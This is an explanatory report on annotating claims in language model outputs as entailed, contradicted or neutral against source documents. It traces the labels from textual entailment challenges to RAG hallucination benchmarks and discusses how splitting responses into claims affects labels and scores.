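# Labelling claims as entailed, contradicted or neutral against a source text

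## What the three labels mean

Labelling claims against a source text checks what a language model has written from documents. An annotator takes one statement from the model's response (the claim), reads the documents the model worked from (the context), and decides whether the context entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The method comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding which of those relations holds between two texts. It is now used to evaluate retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents for a question and a model answers from them. Claims that fail the check are called hallucinations.

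According to a short passage on the American Civil War, the Battle of Gettysburg was fought in and around the Pennsylvania town on July 1–3, 1863, and had the most casualties of any battle in the war. We can compare three claims with this passage.

- "The battle was fought from July 1 to July 3, 1863." Entailed: the dates are in the passage.
- "The battle was fought in 1862." Contradicted: if the passage is true and both texts are about the same battle, this claim is false.
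- "The battle resulted in over 50,000 casualties." Neutral: the passage has a ranking and no count.

The passage comes from *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), and the claims about 1863 and about casualties are slightly reworded from the same paper. The 1862 claim was added for contrast. The casualty claim is neutral because the passage gives no grounds for the number, so a reader with nothing else to go on could not tell 50,000 from 30,000. Newcomers tend to resist this label because the figure is about right. Common estimates of the killed, wounded, captured and missing come to roughly 51,000, but the annotator judges the claim only against the passage.

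In symbols, let *D* be the context and *c* the claim, let ⊨ stand for "entails", and let ¬*c* be the denial of the claim. Then:

- entailed means *D* ⊨ *c*;
- contradicted means *D* ⊨ ¬*c*;
- neutral means *D* ⊭ *c* and *D* ⊭ ¬*c*.

*D* ⊭ *c* is a weaker condition than *D* ⊨ ¬*c*, because a context can fail to support a claim without ruling it out, as with the casualty figure.

Each claim has exactly one label, provided the context is consistent. In classical logic, a self-contradictory context entails every claim and its denial, so every claim would be both entailed and contradicted. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) define their labels in nearly these symbols, and they removed self-contradictory documents before annotation.

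Entailment in one direction also doesn't guarantee entailment in the other. "July 1–3, 1863" entails "in the summer of 1863", but not the reverse. If the passage had given only the year, the claim with the exact days would have been neutral. Annotators easily miss this kind of extra precision because everything else in the claim matches the source.

### How certain the inference has to be

Logicians say that *D* entails *c* only if *c* is true in every possible circumstance in which *D* is true. Annotators usually use a looser test, which comes from research on textual entailment, an older name for NLI. In that research, the context is called the text, *T*, and the claim is called the hypothesis, *H*. Under the definition in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, *T* entails *H* if someone who has read *T* would normally conclude that *H* is "most likely true".

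One pair from the first challenge shows how the label "entailed" differs from strict logical entailment. The text reports a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who set out the task in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), note that he might have left the airport severely wounded and died in 1994. They still count the pair as entailed because the inference is very probable. They also accept the inference from guerrillas killing "a peasant" to guerrillas killing "a civilian", although a peasant could be a combatant.

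The looser test works like a pair of thresholds on how probable the claim is for a reader who accepts the context. The claim is entailed above the high threshold, contradicted below the low one, and neutral in between, though annotators don't compute an actual probability. The strict test sets the thresholds at certainty, which makes many ordinary inferences neutral. Relaxing the thresholds moves some neutral claims to entailed and others to contradicted. Two teams can therefore apply the same three labels carefully and still report different shares of neutral claims because one team required more certainty than the other.

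Published guidelines differ in this way. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, discusses the claim "Shakira is Canadian" next to a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer. Most readers would infer that the claim is probably false. Because a person can have two nationalities, the team advised annotators to withhold judgment unless they found something more explicit, such as a refusal of Canadian citizenship. Under the standard that accepts that the cardinal died in 1993, the claim would probably be labelled contradicted.

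This difference is easy to miss because both papers use the symbol ⊨. Ding and colleagues read it as "logically implied", while Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, read it as "provides sufficient evidence". From here on, this report uses the second, looser sense, because it is the one an annotator can apply to ordinary prose.

Organisers built the pairs for the early challenges and told annotators to avoid vague examples, where the inference was somewhat likely but not clearly very likely. RAG annotators have a harder task because they must also label any doubtful claims in a model's response.

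### From textual entailment to RAG

The 2005 challenge had only two labels, True and False, and False covered both hypotheses that the text ruled out and those it left open. The organisers piloted a three-way version in 2007 and made it the main task in 2008, by which time the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had joined them. According to NIST's *TAC 2008 Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) Track*, the aim was to push systems to make more precise distinctions, separating hypotheses that are unknown on the basis of a text from those the text shows to be false.

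The 2008 test set has clear examples of Unknown and Contradiction. One text reports that a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp in Iowa. "Four boy scouts were killed by a tornado" is Unknown, because some of the dead may have been adults. Another text attributes a drop in British inflation to falling food prices, so "Food prices are on the increase" is a Contradiction. Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues report in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that 50% of the 1,000 pairs were Entailment, 35% Unknown and 15% Contradiction. The three-way task was very hard for systems at the time. Their average accuracy was 0.51, compared with 0.50 for answering Entailment every time.

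Two much larger collections, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI, 2015) and MultiNLI (2018), kept the three relations and made "neutral" the usual name for the challenge's "Unknown" label.

FEVER is a fact verification task, so someone has to find the relevant passage, whereas in NLI the annotator receives it along with the claim. Thorne and colleagues had people write 185,445 claims by extracting and altering Wikipedia sentences, and had annotators label each one Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. The annotators judged whether the sentences they had selected, taken alone, gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it. Evidence could be indirect. For example, a sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai."

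NotEnoughInfo is therefore similar to neutral but not the same. It applies when nothing in Wikipedia would settle the claim, so it records the result of a search, whereas neutral describes how a claim relates to one particular text. NotEnoughInfo claims have no evidence sentences attached, so Thorne and colleagues had to supply some to train a classifier on them, either from the nearest Wikipedia page or at random.

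RAG brought back the fixed context, since the annotator judges the response against the documents the system retrieved. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers answers that cite a reference, including answers from the search engine New Bing. Its framework, AttrScore, labels them attributable, contradictory or extrapolatory. An answer that put German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% is contradictory, because the figure on the cited page was 3.81%. An answer that gave $6.34 as the highest average price of a gallon of petrol, in California, is extrapolatory, because the cited article was about petrol prices but had no such figure for California.

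The labels here come directly from NLI. Yue and colleagues trained models on examples from SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, converting the old labels to the new ones. They also made extrapolatory examples by swapping in a document that lacked the answer. For a question about which apostle had a thorn in his side, one substitute was an encyclopedia article on the letter thorn. That pair is neutral because the document is irrelevant. A neutral claim is much harder to notice when the passage is on topic and the model has added a detail to it, as with the Gettysburg casualty claim.

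*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) uses the NLI names again, but for very small claims, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The datasets TRIVIA+ (Chen and colleagues) and VeriGray (Ding and colleagues) use their own label names. The table shows how the labels in all five schemes correspond.

| Dataset | What it is | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral | Outside the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
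| FEVER | 185,445 short claims to check against Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo | – |
| AttrScore | Answers paired with a reference, including 242 test examples from New Bing | Attributable | Contradictory | Extrapolatory | – |
| RefChecker | About 11,000 claim-triplets from 2,100 responses by seven models | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | – |
| TRIVIA+ | 3,224 answers by three models to questions with source texts, some very long | Supported | Contradicted | Not Mentioned | Supplementary |
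| VeriGray | 2,044 sentences from summaries by language models | Explicitly-Supported, Implicitly-Supported | Contradicting | Fabricated, Out-Dependent | No-Fact, Ambiguous |

The last column exists because some sentences make no claim about the subject. TRIVIA+ labels "The answer is based on my understanding of the article" as Supplementary, and VeriGray labels "Would you like to learn more?" as No-Fact. Ambiguous is for sentences whose label depends on how they are read.

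VeriGray divides neutral sentences into two kinds, Out-Dependent and Fabricated. Let *E* be knowledge of the world beyond the document *D*. A sentence is Out-Dependent if *D* alone does not entail it but *D* and *E* together do. It is Fabricated if *D* does not contradict it and *D* and *E* together do not entail it. Ding and colleagues count Fabricated sentences as unfaithful and treat Out-Dependent ones as a grey zone. The Gettysburg casualty claim would be Out-Dependent if a reliable page gave the figure. The section on neutral claims discusses how much of *E* an annotator may use.

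### Faithful and correct are different properties

None of these labels records whether a claim is true. A response is faithful if the context entails every claim in it. It is factually correct if its claims agree with the world. Valjakka and colleagues, at the University of Helsinki, wrote the two standards down as formulas, each with the value 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 otherwise. With *a* for the answer and *D* for the source (they write *R*, since their sources are short reference answers to quiz-like questions), the formulas are:

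$$y_{\text{faith}}(a, D) = \mathbf{1}[\exists c \in \text{claims}(a) : D \not\models c]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a, D) = \mathbf{1}[\exists c \in \text{claims}(a) : D \models \neg c \lor (\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg \text{true}(c))]$$

Under the faithfulness formula, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the source does not entail, whether that claim is contradicted or neutral. Under the correctness formula, an answer is a hallucination if it contains a claim that the source contradicts, or a false claim that is specific enough to verify (a date, a name, a number). Annotators judged whether claims were true by looking at the reference first, and could then consult other sources.

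Valjakka and colleagues compare the formulas on four kinds of answer. The examples below show each kind for the question "When did the Battle of Gettysburg take place?", with the passage from the start of this section as the source.

| Answer | Kind of answer | Faithfulness formula | Correctness formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "July 1–3, 1863." | Correct core, nothing added | 0 | 0 |
| "July 1–3, 1863, with Ulysses S. Grant commanding the Union army." | Correct core, false addition (George Meade commanded) | 1 | 1 |
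| "In 1862." | Wrong core | 1 | 1 |
| "July 1–3, 1863, with over 50,000 casualties." | Correct core, true addition that the source lacks | 1 | 0 |

The two standards differ only when an answer adds something true that the source doesn't contain. Such additions can be common in practice, because language models elaborate. Valjakka and colleagues found that automatic labellers following the faithfulness rule flagged many answers that people had judged factually correct (see the later discussion of models as labellers). They do not conclude that faithfulness is the wrong standard. It is often the intended one for RAG and summarisation, since documents are retrieved so that the answer can be based on them.

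If everything the source entails is true, then every incorrect answer is also unfaithful. An answer fails on correctness when the source contradicts one of its claims or when a claim is false. The source entails neither kind of claim, so the answer fails on faithfulness too. Faithfulness is the stricter standard because it also rejects neutral claims that are true or too vague to verify.

The supposition that the source is true matters because retrieved web pages contain mistakes, and an answer that repeats one is faithful but wrong. The four kinds of answer leave out this case, which is reasonable for quiz questions with vetted references. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues told annotators to choose Supported when the article backs a claim, even if the claim is clearly wrong by common knowledge. Conversely, if a model corrects a mistake in its source without saying so, the corrected claim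 contradicts the context, and the answer counts as a hallucination under both formulas, including the one meant to measure correctness. The looser test of entailment also allows a little error even when the text has no mistake. If the cardinal had in fact lived until 1994, "died in 1993" would have been entailed but false.

Much of the literature divides unfaithful claims into intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which the source cannot verify. Valjakka and colleagues, who credit the distinction to earlier work including that of Maynez and colleagues (2020), match these terms to the formal conditions. A claim *c* is intrinsic if *D* ⊨ ¬*c*, and extrinsic if *D* neither entails nor contradicts it, so the two terms correspond to the labels contradicted and neutral. The 1862 date is an intrinsic hallucination and the casualty figure an extrinsic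 one. An extrinsic hallucination can be true, but some authors reserve "hallucination" for falsehoods, so a reader comparing hallucination rates has to check which usage applies.

### What a two-way label loses

Many evaluations need only a yes or a no, but it is still better to collect all three labels, because they are easy to merge into two and can't be separated again without going back to the texts. The 2008 challenge offered both a two-way and a three-way task, and the organisers scored three-way submissions on the two-way task by merging Contradiction and Unknown into No Entailment.

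Combining contradicted and neutral claims under one label hides the kind of error. The source probably contains the right answer to a contradicted claim, whereas a reader has to check a neutral claim elsewhere and may find that it was correct. For a developer, contradictions suggest that the model misread its sources, while a run of neutral claims suggests that retrieval missed something or that the model filled gaps from memory. Yue and colleagues argue that knowing the type of error helps people use a model safely and helps developers build a specific remedy. They also distinguish their labels from a scale of full, partial and no support, which puts contradicted and unmentioned claims together under "no support".

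A merged figure is also easy to misread when contradictions are only a small part of it. In VeriGray, about 12% of sentences are Fabricated and 9% Out-Dependent, against roughly 3% Contradicting. Merging them gives a rate of about 24%, eight times the rate at which models contradict their documents. A merged label can also hide changes. Hu and colleagues found that contradictions fell from 25% of claims when models answered from memory to 13% with retrieved documents and 6% with clean ones. A two-way label would have combined that decline with any change in neutral claims.

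Using only two labels, entailed and not entailed, still has an advantage because the line between contradicted and neutral is hard to draw. Giampiccolo and colleagues report that their annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a text conflicted with a hypothesis or only failed to settle it, and they discarded those pairs. A team that will only ever report the share of entailed claims can avoid this problem by using two labels. Any other team is better off collecting three labels and merging them afterwards.

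## Dividing a response into claims

An annotator can label a claim only once someone has decided what counts as one claim. Models write continuous prose, and a single sentence often has several facts in it. Suppose a model with the Gettysburg passage as its context writes: "The Battle of Gettysburg took place in Pennsylvania. It was fought on July 1–3, 1863, and resulted in over 50,000 casualties." The passage gives the place and the dates but no casualty count. The label for the second sentence depends on the unit:

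| Unit | What the annotator judges | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Both sentences together | Neutral |
| Sentence | "It was fought on July 1–3, 1863, and resulted in over 50,000 casualties." | Neutral |
| Sub-sentence claim | "The battle was fought on July 1–3, 1863." | Entailed |
| | "The battle resulted in over 50,000 casualties." | Neutral |
| Claim-triplet | (Battle of Gettysburg, fought on, July 1–3, 1863) | Entailed |
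| | (Battle of Gettysburg, resulted in, over 50,000 casualties) | Neutral |

A unit that joins several facts is entailed only if the context entails all of them. It is contradicted if the context contradicts any of them, and neutral otherwise. Here, the sentence with the casualty figure and the whole response both get the same label as the figure itself. The share of entailed units in the same response is 0 of 1 when it is labelled whole, 1 of 2 when it is split into sentences, and 2 of 3 when it is split into smaller claims (including the one about Pennsylvania). Two hallucination rates are comparable only if both teams counted the same kind of unit.

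People also don't reliably apply the strict rule to large units. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied four summarisation benchmarks in which each summary had a single human label, faithful or not. They had five language models judge every sentence separately, then scored each summary by both the minimum of those judgments, under which one bad sentence fails the summary, and the mean, which gives partial credit. The human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

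A model's false alarm affects the minimum more than the mean, so the team checked 492 sentences by hand and found the models accurate enough for the comparison to hold. They also reviewed summaries that people had called faithful even though all five models had flagged the same sentence. The reviewer agreed with the models on 61 of 78 such sentences. Some annotators seem to read "Is this summary faithful?" as "Is it mostly right?" Smaller units make this kind of averaging less likely, though Zhang and colleagues found something similar within single sentences.

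### How RefChecker extracts triplets

Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Centric Hallucination Detection*, the published version of the RefChecker paper, describe how they produce and check claim-triplets:

1. A language model, the extractor, receives the question and the response, but not the context. Its instructions are to list the content of the response as triplets and to ignore whether that content is true.
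2. Two worked examples show it the format. In one, a short answer about Tesla's robot Optimus becomes seven triplets, such as (Optimus, under development by, Tesla, Inc.). In the other, the whole answer is "11 years", and the subject of the triplet comes from the question.
3. An annotator or a checker compares each triplet with the context and chooses Entailment, Contradiction or Neutral.
4. If a triplet misstates what the response meant, the annotator marks it as a "bad triplet" instead, and the team removes it.

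The last option lets annotators avoid labelling statements that the model never made, but it can't restore facts that the extractor missed. When GPT-4 Turbo graded the extractors, 92.4% of GPT-4's triplets were faithful to the response (precision), and they captured 88.6% of the response's facts (recall), so about one fact in nine was never checked. Mistral 7B, a small open model, captured only 68.2% of the facts before the team trained it for the task.

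Hu and colleagues preferred triplets to short sentences because short sentences tend to overlap. One of their examples is a statement that the English new wave band A Flock of Seagulls originally performed "I Ran (So Far Away)" in 1983. Dividing it into short sentences gives five claims, including that the song "was originally performed" and that the band originally performed it. Dividing it into triplets gives three. The year is a hallucination, so the same mistake makes up one claim in five with short sentences and one in three with triplets.

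Hu and colleagues compared units by dividing their benchmark's 2,100 responses in all four ways and running seven checkers on each version. They gave each response the worst label found in any of its units. They scored these labels by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three labels and averages the results with equal weight, however rare a label is. Sentences scored about 5 points above whole responses, and sub-sentence claims 3.5 points below sentences. Triplets did best, about 10 points above whole responses. The team attributes the lower score for sub-sentence claims partly to overlap and partly to poor extraction.

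The published version leaves out one of the seven checkers, Claude 2, and lists scores for the other six. Averaging the five checkers other than GPT-4 shows where most of the gain came from:

| Checker | Whole response | Sentence | Sub-sentence claim | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of the five smaller checkers | 45.9 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 57.1 |

Checking triplets instead of whole responses raised the smaller checkers' scores by 11 points, but GPT-4's by only 3. The human annotators had also labelled triplets, so the correct answers were based on the same unit as the best-scoring method. This 2024 result comes from models that are now several generations old, and it is weak evidence that a strong checker needs triplets today.

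### Whether splitting helps, and how far to go

Later results are mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims into atomic facts (very small claims) made almost no change in accuracy for GPT-4 and brought no consistent benefit for specialised checkers. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four, and the paper recommends against it until it clearly improves accuracy. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), checkers may do best on claims of a different size from those an extractor supplies, so a size that suits one checker may not suit another.

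Whether splitting helps also depends on the evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about 6 points on the PHEMEPlus dataset when each sub-claim came with its own matching evidence. Repeating the same evidence for every sub-claim removed nearly all of the gain. On the MMM-Fact dataset, splitting without matching evidence lowered the score by nearly 7 points.

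*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), which tests newer models including Claude Opus 4.6, suggests that whether splitting helps also depends on what the label is for. Judging the answer as a whole was cheaper and more accurate when the correct label depended on completeness, which makes sense because a list of correct claims doesn't show what an answer left out. On common misconceptions, splitting the answer was competitive, and significantly better for two of the models. Splitting is more likely to help with faithfulness than with completeness, because faithfulness concerns what a response contains.

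These experiments measure models. For human annotators, the stronger arguments for splitting are that it counters averaging and shows which fact failed.

There is no natural smallest claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This can be divided into one claim per state, but it could also be reduced further to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". People and models also differ in how finely they divide sentences. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of those 66.

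Splitting a response too finely distorts any count of its claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) quotes four claims that an earlier system, SAFE, extracted about one museum: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A source text that confirmed only that it is a Napoleonic museum would entail the first two of the four, although the first is trivial.

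### What splitting destroys

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove words that its meaning depends on. Hu and colleagues, who write claims as triplets, give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 but not in 2022. An annotator comparing this triplet with a 2022 article that names Joe Biden as president would probably label it contradicted, even if the response had specified 2018 and the article didn't conflict with that.

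Extraction can drop conditions and attributions just as easily. "Customers can get a refund if they return the item within 30 days" becomes "Customers can get a refund", which is a broader claim. "The company says its filter removes all lead" becomes "The filter removes all lead", which asserts what the original only attributed to the company. A context that entails both full sentences may leave both short versions neutral, and the extractor's mistake is then counted as the model's.

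Pronouns cause a more visible problem. Song and colleagues found that another system, FActScore, had extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. Nobody can check that claim without knowing who "his" refers to.

Splitting can even hide an error by dividing a false statement into claims that are each correct. RefChecker's Optimus example has one triplet for the robot's announcement at Tesla's AI Day and another for the date of AI Day, August 19, 2021. Tesla held another AI Day on September 30, 2022. If a response wrongly said Optimus was announced at AI Day on that later date, the same division would produce (announcement of Optimus, occurred at, AI Day) and (AI Day, held on, September 30, 2022). A context covering both events would entail each triplet, so the wrong announcement date would go undetected.

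Song and colleagues therefore designed VeriScore to extract claims about a single event or state, with the modifiers needed to identify it, rather than the smallest possible claims. For example, it keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim. The extractor is also given up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, which helps it replace pronouns. In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

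Larger claims bring back some of the difficulty of labelling a whole response, because a claim with three parts can be correct in only two of them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly accepted multi-part statements when the evidence supported only part of them.

Extraction errors don't always have a large effect on the final score. In *VetScore* (2026), which covers a checker for long veterinary answers, a manual review of 120 divided passages found problems in 11. Five of these slightly changed the meaning, and two had an unresolved reference. Correcting the problems changed the score by only 0.006 on average across the 120 passages. Most of the errors were minor, though an average can hide a serious mistake in one answer.

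### Claimify and ambiguous sentences

Metropolitansky and Larson, at Microsoft Research, designed a method called Claimify that extracts a claim only when its meaning is reasonably certain. It takes a question and an answer, divides the answer into sentences, and has a language model process each sentence in three stages:

1. **Selection.** The model decides whether the sentence has any verifiable content. It drops sentences with none and rewrites mixed sentences to keep only the verifiable part.
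2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows more than one reading. It rewrites the sentence if the question and the surrounding text settle the meaning. If they don't, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops it.
3. **Decomposition.** The model divides what remains into claims that stand alone, usually with square brackets around anything it has inferred from the question or the surrounding text.

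The sentence "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and ..." is ambiguous because AI may have advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. Context resolves the ambiguity if a group of readers would probably agree on one reading. They would if the surrounding text mentioned that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, but not if it only called both companies environmental pioneers.

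When Claimify drops an ambiguous sentence, it also drops any part that is clear. It dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. The loss is small, but any hallucination in a dropped sentence goes unlabelled. Ding and colleagues keep such sentences in VeriGray. Their annotators work out a label for each reading and use Ambiguous only if the labels differ. One summary says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports 2007 as the date of the protests but not as the date of the move, so the sentence is supported on one reading and fabricated on the other. Labelling each reading takes more work than dropping the sentence, but an ambiguous sentence still gets an ordinary label if all its readings agree on one.

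To test whether extraction had distorted the response, Metropolitansky and Larson checked that the original sentence, read with its question and surrounding text, entails the extracted claim. Annotators later look for the same relation, but with the context as the premise instead of the response. In the extraction test, an existing NLI model disagreed with the researchers on 32 of 80 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while GPT-4o, given written instructions, disagreed on five.

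"Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims" compares Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and a method called DnD on answers from Microsoft Copilot. It also measures how much of the verifiable content each method captured and how much unverifiable content it left out.

| Method | Claims tested | Entailed by the original sentence | Verifiable content captured | Unverifiable content left out |
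|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

An extractor can score well on entailment by extracting very little. VeriScore has the highest entailment score in the table but misses more than 40% of the verifiable content, which therefore never gets labelled.

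The entailment test also catches a claim that goes beyond its source sentence, for example by dropping a condition, but not one that only loses a limiting detail. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence in which John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. On an ordinary reading, that sentence entails "John Smith supports government regulations". But a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false.

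They therefore added a test that compares each claim with a version containing as much of the missing detail as possible, to check whether the evidence leads to the same verdict. Claimify did well on about 80.5% of claims and the other methods on 78% to 79%, a slight advantage. Claimify also doesn't solve the problem of the presidential triplet. It may accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" without a date, because no phrase in the sentence has two meanings.

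### Making claims stand alone

Annotators can repair many damaged claims by restoring the missing information. In *Molecular Facts* (2024), Gunjal and Durrett require the rewritten claim to mean on its own what the original meant in context, and to add as little as possible. For example, a claim about someone called Jansson may need the words "Swedish footballer" to identify the right person. The prompt in *FaithLens* (2025) also requires minimal changes. One of its examples replaces "It" with "Poetry" and changes almost nothing else.

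It may help to make each sentence stand alone before splitting it into claims. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compares the output of several procedures with claims written by people. The best procedure worked in this order and had an F1 of 81.8 using Gemini 3 Pro.

Rewriting a claim is risky because the source must then entail every detail the rewrite adds. If the source never gives Jansson's nationality, a rewriter who adds "Swedish" turns an entailed claim into a neutral one. Metropolitansky and Larson criticise the method in *Molecular Facts* for taking such details from the model's memory instead of the surrounding text. Claimify puts additions in brackets, which makes them easier to spot, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

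Questions are a safer source of missing information, but they can contain mistakes. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracts claims from the question and answer together, because many answers make sense only alongside the question. RefChecker does the same in its "11 years" example, where the question is about Andre Weiss's time at the "University of Dijon in Paris". The resulting triplet includes "in Paris". Dijon is not in Paris, so a strict annotator could fault the model for the questioner's mistake. The annotator should use details from the question to identify what the answer is about, and judge only what the answer adds.

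The rewriter should not see the source text. If a response confuses two people and the rewriter takes the right name from the source text, the error disappears before anyone can label it.

Rewriting restores the surrounding information that splitting removes, so the two steps work against each other. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes that automatic checkers avoid this conflict by keeping the pieces but scoring the evidence against the full claim. Annotators can do something similar by reading each claim beside the whole response.

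### "Partially supported" as an alternative

An annotator can also keep a partly supported sentence whole and give it a separate label. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite and labels them Supported, Partially-Supported or Not-Supported. The Gettysburg sentence would be Partially-Supported, because the passage gives the dates but not the casualties.

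The team also split the sentences. GPT-3.5 divided each one into subclaims, three on average, and crowd workers labelled the subclaims. A sentence was Supported if all its subclaims were, Not-Supported if none had any support, and Partially-Supported otherwise. Before the labelling, workers had checked how 700 sentences were divided and found that 8.6% had an omission or a distortion, which the team corrected by hand. The same material gave very different figures for the two units:

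| Unit | Supported | Partially-Supported | Not-Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Subclaim | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

These shares show that splitting reduces partial support but doesn't eliminate it, since nearly a fifth of the subclaims were still only partly supported. They don't measure how often Wikipedia's citations fail, because the team had removed easy cases.

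The weakness of the partial label is that it doesn't show which part failed or how. "Fought on July 1–3, 1863, with over 50,000 casualties" and "fought on July 1–3, 1863, in Ohio" would both be Partially-Supported, although the passage is silent on the casualties and contradicts the location. Kamoi and colleagues recovered some of this information by having workers mark the unsupported words, which made up about a quarter of each partly supported subclaim. (RAGTruth, a dataset covered in the section on disagreement, also has labels for individual stretches of text.)

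A team that splits a sentence into claims and labels each one with the three labels can still give the whole sentence a partial label afterwards. The partial label is more useful for sentences that are hard to split. One example from Song and colleagues is the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. Its parts are hard to separate without losing the point, and a source might well support only some of them.

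### Text that makes no claim

Greetings, offers of help and remarks about the answer itself make no factual claims that the context could entail or contradict. Labelling them neutral would count them as hallucinations. VeriGray's annotators therefore first decide whether a sentence has any factual content, and label it No-Fact if it has none. Chen and colleagues define TRIVIA+'s Supplementary label differently, as text that doesn't pertain to the question, and allow it only if no other label applies. That restriction is important because an off-topic sentence can still make a factual claim that needs checking, such as a remark about the Battle of Antietam in an answer about Gettysburg.

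VeriGray keeps No-Fact sentences as a separate class, while TRIVIA+ counts Supplementary sentences as faithful. Counting them as faithful doesn't change whether a response contains a hallucination, but it can raise the share of faithful sentences. A response with two entailed sentences, one neutral sentence and two pleasantries is 80% faithful if the pleasantries count and 67% if they don't. Leaving them out is better, because otherwise a model could improve its score by adding pleasantries.

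Some kinds of text contain many more factual claims than others. Annotators found a factual claim in 63% of sentences in the Copilot answers that Metropolitansky and Larson used. Song and colleagues extracted an average of 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books, but 0.03 from creative stories.

Teams that reuse an existing extractor should check what it treats as verifiable. Claimify and VeriScore were built for fact-checking against the web, and VeriScore is designed to skip fiction. But if the context is a short story, "The dragon guarded the bridge" is a claim that the context can entail or contradict. "The documents do not give a casualty figure" is also a claim about the context, though it may look like a remark about the answer, and a document that gives the figure contradicts it.

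## Deciding whether the context entails a claim

To decide whether a claim is entailed, the annotator looks for text in the context that would establish it. This takes three steps:

1. Find the passages that bear on the claim.
2. Mark the least text that would be enough to establish it.
3. Ask whether the claim could be false while the marked text is true.

A claim is entailed if it couldn't be false while the source text is true. If it could be, the annotator looks for more evidence and, finding none, labels the claim contradicted or neutral.

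*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives annotators an example in which a passage dates the opening of the New York City subway to 1904 and an answer dates it to "late 1904". The text to mark is "Opened in 1904". If the subway had opened in March 1904, the passage would be true and the answer false, so the passage does not entail the answer. The subway did open in October, but an annotator who knows this has to set it aside.

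"Could be false" means that the claim would be false in some realistic situation. Under the looser test of entailment, remote possibilities, such as the cardinal surviving until 1994, don't count.

Marking as little text as possible makes any gap between the evidence and the claim easier to see and lets a second annotator check the decision quickly. Chen and colleagues ask annotators to highlight the minimum number of phrases. They also warn them not to rely only on highlights supplied by someone else, which may miss important information elsewhere in the article. For example, a later paragraph may limit a finding to one group of patients, so the annotator should read beyond the marked text before choosing a label.

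Ding and colleagues say that finding the evidence takes the most time. Their annotation tool highlights the passages most likely to be relevant to each sentence. This is a sensible way to save time, but an annotator should still search the rest of the document before deciding that a claim has no support.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues at Google base their guidelines on a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to a source text *P* if a "generic hearer" would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of the time it was made. The time matters for statements such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was true in 2021 but not in 2010.

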